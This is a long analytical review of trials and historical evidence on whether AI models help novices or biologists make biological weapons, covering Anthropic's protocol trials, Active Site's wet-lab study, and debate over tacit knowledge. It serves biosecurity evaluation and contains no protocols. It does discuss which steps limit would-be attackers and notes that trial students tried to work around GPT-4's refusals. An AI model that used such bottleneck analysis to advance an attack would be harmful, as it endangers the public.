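Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 without them. The protections included classifiers, automated filters that block a narrow class of dangerous material in real time. Anthropic described applying them to Opus 4 as a precaution. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but it had not established that the model could do so.

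Anthropic has since assumed by default that its most capable models need these protections. This is prudent, but it leaves much less reason to keep measuring how far non-specialists get with each new model. Its later controlled trials in biology recruited people with doctorates, largely to check for more advanced dangers. The controlled scores for non-specialists still come mainly from the Claude models of mid-2025.

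### Trials with trained biologists

Participants in the later trials had a narrower and more technical task. They had to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus already described in print. In one trial, which Anthropic ran for its Claude Opus 4.5 system card (2025), biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those without it.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which it first released only to selected organisations. The trial used a version of the model without safeguards. The participants had doctorate-level training in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence, and each had 16 hours. The rubric listed 18 critical failures.

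| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the control group's average at about ten critical failures. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Nobody in the trial wrote a complete protocol. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other two groups had three days, which may be why Opus 4.6 appears worse than its predecessor.

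Accounts of the trial also give scores as a fraction of the rubric's 96 points. They agree on 0.64 for the biologists with Mythos Preview but differ on the control group. Some give 0.37, while *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, gives 0.27. The discrepancy may arise because Anthropic's comparison includes two control groups, one of them from the Opus 4.5 trial. The score with Mythos Preview is about 1.7 times the control score if the control figure is 0.37, and 2.4 times if it is 0.27. The counts of critical failures are more certain and bear more directly on whether a protocol would work.

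The last line of the table shows that Mythos Preview, working alone, wrote protocols about as good as those of trained biologists who were using it. Someone without a doctorate could therefore, in principle, get a protocol of the same quality with the unrestricted model and the same software tools, but would probably be much less able than a biologist to find and fix its four fatal errors.

In a second Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists, again without weapons expertise, had up to 16 hours to write a broader plan for how someone might cause a biological catastrophe. The graders did not judge any plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed, and they thought the results were in line with those of earlier models. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so the graders had no plans from similar people working without the model to compare against, and had to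 estimate how much it had helped each author.

Anthropic changed the trial format in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). Five teams each combined a biologist, a specialist in operations and an experienced LLM user, which made the trial more likely to show what the model could do. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the plan, with the least on acquiring and producing the agent. Reviewers stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in all of them. A lone individual would have at most one of the three members' skills.

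Anthropic was more alarmed by a harmless exercise than by any of the attack plans. Six biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. The work took 16 hours, and the graders estimated that it would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

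Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to show that. If all six had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the trial can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

The exercise still helped to change Anthropic's safeguards. A model reaches the company's higher threshold if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach it, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It then gave Fable 5, the public version, additional classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and began a programme to give vetted users access to the restricted abilities.

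Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with five biologists. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Together the two exercises suggest that Claude narrows the gap between a general biologist and a specialist, but they provide little evidence about people who are not biologists.

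### What a grade on a plan can show

A plan can get a high average score and still be unworkable. If it gets 63 of a rubric's 100 items right, the other 37 may include one that the plan can't work without. Plans also get credit for partial progress, so scores can rise for years before anyone writes a workable plan, which makes them useful mainly as an early warning.

Mowshowitz estimates that if protocols average four critical failures, about 2% will have none, which he treats as the chance of success. That figure assumes failures occur independently and at random. He notes that some failures might instead occur every time, in which case the chance would be zero. The scores of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview somewhat support this second possibility, though the group is too small to settle it. At most two of them had fewer than four critical failures, whereas random failures would produce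 four or five such people.

Even a 2% rate of sound plans would matter if an attacker could ask for a hundred, but identifying the sound ones would take either expertise or a great deal of laboratory work. Even with a flawless protocol, the attacker would still have to produce the virus. Anthropic stresses that the procedure in its trial is difficult even for experts who have a correct protocol.

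Graders may also miss an error that only an experiment would reveal, or mark down an unusual method that would have worked. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot test the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced. Knowing that a plan's writer had access to an LLM might also sway a grader, so OpenAI concealed this from its graders. Anthropic does not say whether Deloitte's graders knew who had used Claude in the Opus 4 trial.

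Here too, the measured uplift depends on the baseline. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, when LLMs were much weaker, so a large uplift doesn't necessarily mean that Mythos Preview is more helpful than other current models.

Another problem is that companies test their own products. Anthropic chooses the task, the participants, the version of the model and the threshold, and then interprets the result. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside critique of the company's chemical and biological assessment of Mythos 5.1, agrees with the assessment's conclusion but objects to how Anthropic reached it. The assessment relied on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside check of this part of its assessment, although it had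 given other organisations early access to test for different risks.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that its models are safe to sell, but it twice added restrictions to a public product after results that fell short of its own thresholds. It also has an interest in appearing careful, and outsiders cannot check the plans or the grades. Independent graders with confidential access could do most of the checking that full publication would allow, without releasing the best plans, which nobody should publish.

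All these trials, apart from RAND's and the student half of OpenAI's, also leave out the safeguards on an ordinary account. But the unrestricted version is not always the better assistant. Anthropic suspects that the version of Mythos 5.1 its testers used was somewhat worse calibrated than the released model, for example in stating guesses with too much confidence.

### Whether experts gain more than novices

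In OpenAI's trial, the experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students'. But the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent some time trying to work around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could therefore reflect their knowledge of biology, the less restricted model, or both. The students also weren't typical beginners, since their median age was 25 and they had more education and experience than OpenAI had planned for. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

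Anthropic's ratios seem to show that AI helped the less expert group more, with 2.53 for the contractors using Opus 4 and 1.97 for the biologists using Opus 4.5. This comparison is also weak, because the tasks and rubrics were different and because a large ratio is easier to reach from a low starting score. A novice who triples a score of 10% still has a useless plan, while an expert who goes from 60% to 90%, a ratio of only 1.5, may be close to a workable one.

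Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

Anthropic's other observations support the cautious expert's view. Specialists in weapons defence and virology who worked with Mythos Preview could usually produce a scenario they considered largely feasible, but biologists without that background who used the same model could not. The comparison somewhat favours the specialists, because they rated their own scenarios while outside graders rated the biologists'. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, and those who didn't tended to carry the errors into their plans.

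Anthropic also had some of its research fellows, who had scientific training but were not weapons specialists, try to design a new or enhanced agent with Mythos 5.1. The model did much of the design work, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory procedures and practical arrangements. The fellows reported that they had needed their scientific knowledge, which a complete novice would lack, to ask questions that got useful answers.

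## Trials in which novices do laboratory work

Laboratory trials test whether novices can carry out a procedure, not just describe it. Such trials are rare. Hong and colleagues, who ran the largest, describe earlier hands-on studies as tiny, short or both.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Over about three days, participants had to put ready-made DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Anyone who failed could try once more.

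On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed every step, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had done so. The researchers had defined success as finding the protein with a chemical test, which detected it in samples from only three people with o1 and two without it.

Groups of five are too small to estimate how much o1 helped. Even if it made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Only a gap of four or more people would have been statistically significant.

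The participants also had help that a lone attacker would lack. When people in either group got stuck, an expert offered help, for instance with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This help may be why the control group nearly caught up.

Romero-Severson and colleagues consider their results consistent with uplift, but they think studies like this should record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model, rather than aim for statistical significance. In an early version of their pilot, for example, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, and it often gave them confident instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this problem, although participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down.

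Observations like these can help developers decide what a safeguard should block. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest, for example, that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. But ten participants are too few to show whether a model makes success slightly more likely or three times as likely, and how strict safeguards should be depends on that difference.

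### Eight weeks in a laboratory without instructions

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial had 153 participants and ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. Those who took a nonverbal reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. The participants probably learned laboratory work faster than most people would.

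Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants received four hours of training in how to use LLMs before they were assigned to groups.

Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the machines, and pick supplies from an inventory that included many irrelevant items. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but could not ask another person for advice or study the subject at home.

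The first of the five tasks, measuring very small volumes of liquid, was a warm-up. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless virus. Together they represent the main skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus made in the trial could not reproduce on its own, and Active Site describes it as easier to make than some viruses that cause disease. The fifth task was measuring an amount of RNA.

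Neither the staff who graded the results nor the analysts knew which group a sample came from. The researchers registered their main measure in advance. After the trial ended, they relaxed the success criterion for the virus task because the supplies they had provided made the original one unrealistic, but they did not yet know who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped pay for the trial, and staff at several developers advised on its design. Blind grading and advance registration left little room for the industry's involvement to affect the outcome.

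### Who finished and who got further

Few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Making a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
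| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row compares 4 people out of 77 with 5 out of 76. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close (p = 0.059).

Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. Of the 64 people with LLMs, 51 grew the cells successfully (79.7%), compared with 40 of the 64 without them (62.5%), a ratio of 1.28. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.025).

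Leaving out people who stopped coming can distort a randomised trial, because they may have quit for reasons connected with the help they were getting. That probably did not matter much here, since the groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12. The people who kept attending are also arguably more like determined attackers. A bigger concern is that the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only whether LLMs helped. A two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.05, at the usual threshold for significance, and this was one of several tasks that they tested separately. LLMs probably did help novices grow cells, especially since the group with LLMs also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, but the trial is not conclusive.

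The pattern across tasks was the opposite of what the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial. Their simulations assumed that LLMs would add 27 percentage points on assembling DNA, 21 on making the virus and 5 on growing cells. The actual differences were −3, 6 and 14. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which people usually learn from a colleague in the lab. More than half of the control group managed it without a colleague or a model. Assembling DNA begins with a puzzle that people can solve entirely on a computer, and there the LLMs gave no measurable advantage.

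The group with LLMs looks better when partial progress counts. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with LLMs had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step in assembling DNA. Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, probably because it covers only the core tasks, which have 17 steps in total.

These 21 results are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts better tends to stay ahead. The researchers therefore also used a statistical model that counts only the furthest step each person reached on each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further.

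After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that LLMs make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

The observed ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, but the estimate is above 1 because it is also based on the better results on individual tasks. Using those results makes sense because only nine people finished the whole sequence. However, it assumes that LLMs help to a broadly similar degree on different tasks, and the contrast between growing cells and assembling DNA gives some reason to doubt that.

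Hong and colleagues treat 2.62 as a likely upper limit on the average uplift for a single task. The limit for a long chain of tasks could be higher. If LLMs made someone 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, that person would be almost 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. But the tasks in the trial were not independent, because participants had to grow cells before they could try to make the virus, and people who did well at one task tended to do well at others.

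People who succeeded at one of these tasks were much more likely to succeed at the other. If assembling DNA and making the virus had been unrelated skills, about 2% of the control group and 3% of the group with LLMs would have managed both. In fact 6.6% and 5.2% did, so a few capable people account for much of the success. A nonverbal reasoning score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of growing cells successfully, about the same as the increase associated with having LLMs (1.8 times). The danger from novices therefore depends a good deal on the most capable few who might try, and an average over 77 people is a poor guide to how much LLMs help those few.

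### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with LLMs would complete the core tasks. So few people completed them that the trial had much less power than planned. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected outside predictions, which were also too high (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

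With about 76 people in each group and a success rate near 7% without LLMs, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if LLMs roughly tripled the true success rate, to about 20%. Hong and colleagues calculate a 36% chance of detecting an effect if LLMs doubled the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The chance rises to 73% if LLMs tripled the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17.5%.

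A trial of this size would therefore miss a true doubling about three times in five. Detecting one with 80% power would take roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had.

The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with LLMs to 6.9 points better. It only just includes a doubling, which would be an improvement of 6.6 points, and it excludes a tripling and the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues suggested looking for. The trial is good evidence that the LLMs of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Even a doubling, though, would have left about 87% of novices unable to finish this harmless version of the work.

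The low completion rate also complicates the design of future trials. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any uplift is visible. Active Site's core sequence came close to meeting that criterion, but the resulting estimate was very imprecise. Active Site found it easier to detect differences on individual tasks and steps, where success rates were closer to one half, but these are less direct measures of whether someone could build a virus. Recording both, as this trial did, loses less information than relying on either alone.

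### Wrong plans and unpractised hands

Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs made novices far more accurate on biology tasks done at a computer, but the same kind of help did little in the laboratory. Active Site's records show that many of the laboratory failures came before any manual skill was involved. A lack of tacit knowledge, meaning the hands-on skill that good instructions don't supply, is therefore at most a partial explanation. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection.

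Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND. They focused on DNA assembly, where participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. A person with the right software or a good adviser could make these choices without touching any equipment.

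In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with LLMs who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 went on to complete the task. This made it look as though most had failed at the bench, when many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified people by what their notebooks showed they had used in their last attempt. The table shows the new classification of the 77 people with LLMs.

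| Outcome of the DNA task | People with LLMs |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used a wrong combination of DNA pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but a wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but did not finish | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people tried a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original classification had implied a success rate in the laboratory of 12 in 56 (21%). Among those who failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable one.

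Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure. People who chose the wrong pieces might also have been clumsier or less careful, and some would have failed at the bench even with the right plan. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the group with LLMs, compared with 18% of the control group. At best, correcting this one step could have turned the LLMs' worst result into a success rate about 1.75 times the control group's.

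The transcripts show that the models were often at fault when participants made wrong choices. A wrong choice in a notebook does not prove this by itself, because the participant may have left out essential information or misunderstood a correct answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and coped badly with poorly written prompts. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended unsuitable supplies. Participants with LLMs submitted their first requests sooner than the control group but were no quicker to submit a correct one, so at this step they seem to have reached a wrong answer faster.

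Bad advice explains much of why the LLMs did not help with this task, but manual skill and time also mattered. More than half of the people with a workable plan did not finish, some because they ran out of time and others because they made mistakes in the lab that no choice of DNA could have prevented. The counts also do not explain the low success rate on making the virus, which was a separate task.

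This matters for predictions because developers can correct a model's mistakes much faster than novices can acquire manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found consequential errors in the transcripts and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of them. They expect that future trials could show greater uplift.

Tests of the models alone only partly support this. *LABBench2* (2026) notes that models have overtaken the human scores on an older set of questions about cloning (assembling and copying DNA), although it repeats earlier warnings about how those human scores were obtained. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) is a harder test in which the model must produce a complete plan that a laboratory could carry out. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it passed only 27.0% of the protocol-development tasks and failed 14 of the 50 in all ten attempts.

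The errors in *BenchBench-Cloning* were rarely due to missing basic knowledge. Most plans were nearly right but failed because they lacked a check that an experienced molecular biologist would make without thinking and a novice would not. The benchmark also requires more than the step where most of Active Site's participants went wrong, which was a choice from a short list. Current models could well get that choice right and still give a novice a flawed plan for something more complicated.

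Participants in Active Site's trial could have their assembled DNA sequenced, get the results within a day, and ask the model about any mistakes the results revealed. A novice without that service might not learn that a plan was wrong until much later.

### Why the participants preferred YouTube

When the trial ended, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. The comparison slightly disadvantages the LLMs, because participants who preferred them could split their votes among several companies' models, while YouTube had no real rival for video. The group with LLMs used them more than any single website. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that people learn skills like sterile technique more easily by watching a demonstration than by reading text. The control group also had YouTube, so its help is part of the baseline against which the trial measured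 the effect of LLMs.

Between the second week and the last, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the control group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. The control group expected more help from LLMs than the LLM group reported getting. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the work was probably about equally discouraging for both.

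The disappointing results may be partly due to how people used the tools. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though photographs of cell cultures or unfamiliar machines are obvious things to ask about. The trial provides little evidence that better use would have produced better results. People who exchanged more text with the models, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. However, the interval for the effect of heavier use includes both a moderate disadvantage and a large benefit. Heavy users may also have been those struggling most, which would hide any benefit.

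### How far a real attempt would differ

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discusses its limits in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI on real biological work.

Active Site's trial may understate how much AI models help novices, for several reasons. A trial measures a model together with people's ability to use it, and Righetti thinks many participants may be slow to learn how. Other companies can also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Four hours of training and eight weeks of practice may not be enough for a novice to make full use of the model or such tools. An attacker could work for a year, study in the evenings, buy specialised biology software and ask other people for advice, none of which Active Site's participants could do.

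Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be in reality. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they did not have to hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues also simplified the DNA task and let participants treat each task as a separate exercise, so they did not have to use the product of one stage in the next. The completion rates of 5% to 7% are therefore probably higher than the share of similar novices who could do the whole job alone in the same time.

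Both groups had the same laboratory and supplies, so providing them did not necessarily make the trial exaggerate uplift. The trial left out finding equipment and suppliers, so it is unknown whether LLMs would widen or narrow the gap between the groups if participants also had to do this. Removing the safety classifiers, however, affected only the group with LLMs and may have given them more help than an ordinary account would.

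Righetti nonetheless regards the trial as very informative. It measured how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement, and so made the results of later trials easier to interpret. If a repeat with the same tasks found that LLMs raised completion by 15 percentage points, researchers would know what rate it had risen from.

### The cost and timing of another trial

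Active Site has committed to repeating the trial, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to be public. Righetti considers skilled staff harder to find than funding. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. According to Righetti, it cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks can be reused, but most biology benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models outscore the experts.

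He also describes adding another model as straightforward once the participants are there. It would add little cost, but it would make effects harder to detect, because dividing 153 people among three groups would leave 51 in each, and the trial was already too small to detect a doubling. Giving everyone several models at once, as Active Site did, avoids this problem but makes it impossible to tell which model was responsible for the results.

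Timing is harder to fix, because developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti counted four new frontier models released while the trial was running. He proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on each release still predict what people can do. Developers would keep relying on the benchmarks between trials.

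This arrangement depends on the company being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. Righetti accepts that the argument fails for irreversible releases, including those of open-weight models. For those, the trial would have to come first.

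Other dangers would need harder trials. Active Site tested novices on established procedures, where the researchers knew in advance what counted as success. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would mean recruiting scarce specialists, deciding how to score work with no known answer and supervising research that could itself be dangerous. Righetti recommends piloting such trials now. He also advises AI developers to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, because recent filters for biological and similar weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

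## History, expert judgement and forecasts of biological attacks

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that nobody is known to have carried out a mass biological attack with an AI model's help. In September 2026, Volz similarly wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that examples of biological misuse had mostly come from research settings. Laboratory trials stop well short of an attack, so people who want to estimate the danger have to reason from history and expert opinion.

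The lack of attacks is only mildly reassuring. If AI-assisted attacks happened once every two years on average, there would still be about a one in seven chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT came out. The models that worry developers most have also existed only since 2025.

The nearest thing to a real case is a plot that police in Gujarat, India, broke up in November 2025. According to *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), a handler from an Islamic State affiliate directed a doctor from Hyderabad, who tried to make a toxin in his apartment. The doctor looked for materials and suppliers with ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot. Investigators concluded that he had not isolated the toxin. India's National Investigation Agency charged him and two others in May 2026, according to Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror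 conspiracy case* (2026). All of this rests on the investigators' account. Even if it is right, nobody can say what the chatbot added, because the doctor used search engines for the same purpose.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also help a weapons programme. Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm or treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that they were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), thought it would be a leap to infer a secret weapons programme, because scientists in blocked countries also want the best tools for ordinary careers. Koblentz's reading fits the published facts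 better. Under either reading, the scientists had institutional support and were not acting alone.

Biological attacks without AI are rare too. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. One fatal attack in roughly 40 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every seven years to one in more than a thousand years. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

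Failed attempts are more common. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s involving the toxin that the Hyderabad doctor wanted. None caused mass casualties, generally because the attackers' preparations were crude. Forty failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%, and the past record could be a poor guide to future attempts if a model helped attackers avoid the usual mistakes.

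### A cult and an army scientist

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, its own buildings and members with graduate degrees in science. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to make and release biological agents, but it is not known to have killed anyone with them. In its best-documented attempt, in Tokyo in 1993, it released a harmless strain of anthrax bacteria used in animal vaccines.

The cult may have made that mistake because it couldn't get a dangerous strain, or because its scientists didn't realise what they had. An LLM might help with the second problem but could do much less about the first. The cult did kill 14 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo subway in 1995. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term resilience, told Transformer that even then it had not worked out how and where to release the chemical to full effect. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told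 Transformer that this operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory side, which is what most AI tests cover.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. He died in 2008 before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later judged that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the spores came from.

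If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of experience, a suitable laboratory and official permission to handle the material. A chatbot would have helped him very little. He was also not an unvetted individual, since the government had checked him and given him access, though such checks can't guarantee what someone will do years later.

Comparing these two cases can't separate the effect of skill from that of access. The cult had educated people who lacked the right experience, and it failed. The army scientist who succeeded had that experience, but he also had the right material and equipment.

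### How much skill an attacker needs

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University, has collected oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that since the 1980s people have overestimated how much every new technology would make biological weapons easier to develop. She thinks the main obstacles are tacit knowledge and the organisation needed to combine many people's skills.

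One of her examples is a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent a plant in Kazakhstan samples and an extensive written procedure, but the plant's staff couldn't make the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the procedure to the new site took another three years of experiments. The effort took five years in total, and the result still differed from the original.

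Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such delays to missing knowledge that no single person can have in full. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not notice what they are doing right. Some exists only in a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation runs its work. Secret programmes also learn more slowly, because their security measures keep members from sharing what they know. She cites Aum among the programmes that suggest the threat of detection alone can make people stop work, move equipment or destroy material.

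On this view, an LLM's instructions are another written procedure. A person who needs the model's help also can't tell when the help is wrong, which *Bio hazards* (2026), an article in *The Economist*, calls the fundamental paradox of uplift.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that good instructions are not enough, because the people who failed were professionals with samples and state funding. It is weaker evidence about lone attackers, who could settle for something far smaller and cruder than a military weapon. The plant also had no LLM, which can answer follow-up questions and analyse photographs of a failed experiment. It is disputed whether an LLM can replace part of what the visiting designers provided.

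The paradox also seems overstated, because even a novice can tell from a failed experiment that some of the advice may have been bad, though not which step to change.

Jia and colleagues, writing for SecureBio with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, think "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn.

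| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the hardest of these skills are barriers for novices. But they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so an attacker may not need an expert's judgement. They point out that US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

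These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learned it from teachers and colleagues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says skill spreads this way, and Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* likewise places the missing knowledge in practitioners' "hands and heads". Active Site's trial is a better test because its novices had no teacher. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells, which supports SecureBio's view of single skills. But only about one person in 15 completed all three core tasks, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of combining them. Which view applies to an attack depends largely on whether its simplest route is more like one of those tasks or the whole series. SecureBio can hardly settle this in public, because it would have to describe the route.

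Others doubt the tacit-knowledge barrier for different reasons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) discusses the Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a working bomb. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes learn dangerous practical work alone, but it is a single case, selected because he succeeded, and chemicals don't have to be kept alive as many biological agents do. The Belfer Center expects LLMs to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience. Götting suggested to *Transformer* that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of practice, whereas an LLM can. That would explain the models' high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it would not apply to manual skills.

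### What evidence would decide

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio are partly discussing different outcomes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is considering a working weapon, which requires every stage from production to release, while SecureBio is concerned with any dangerous outcome an amateur could reach. Before a trial could decide between them, they would have to agree on which result counts and each predict how many novices would achieve it.

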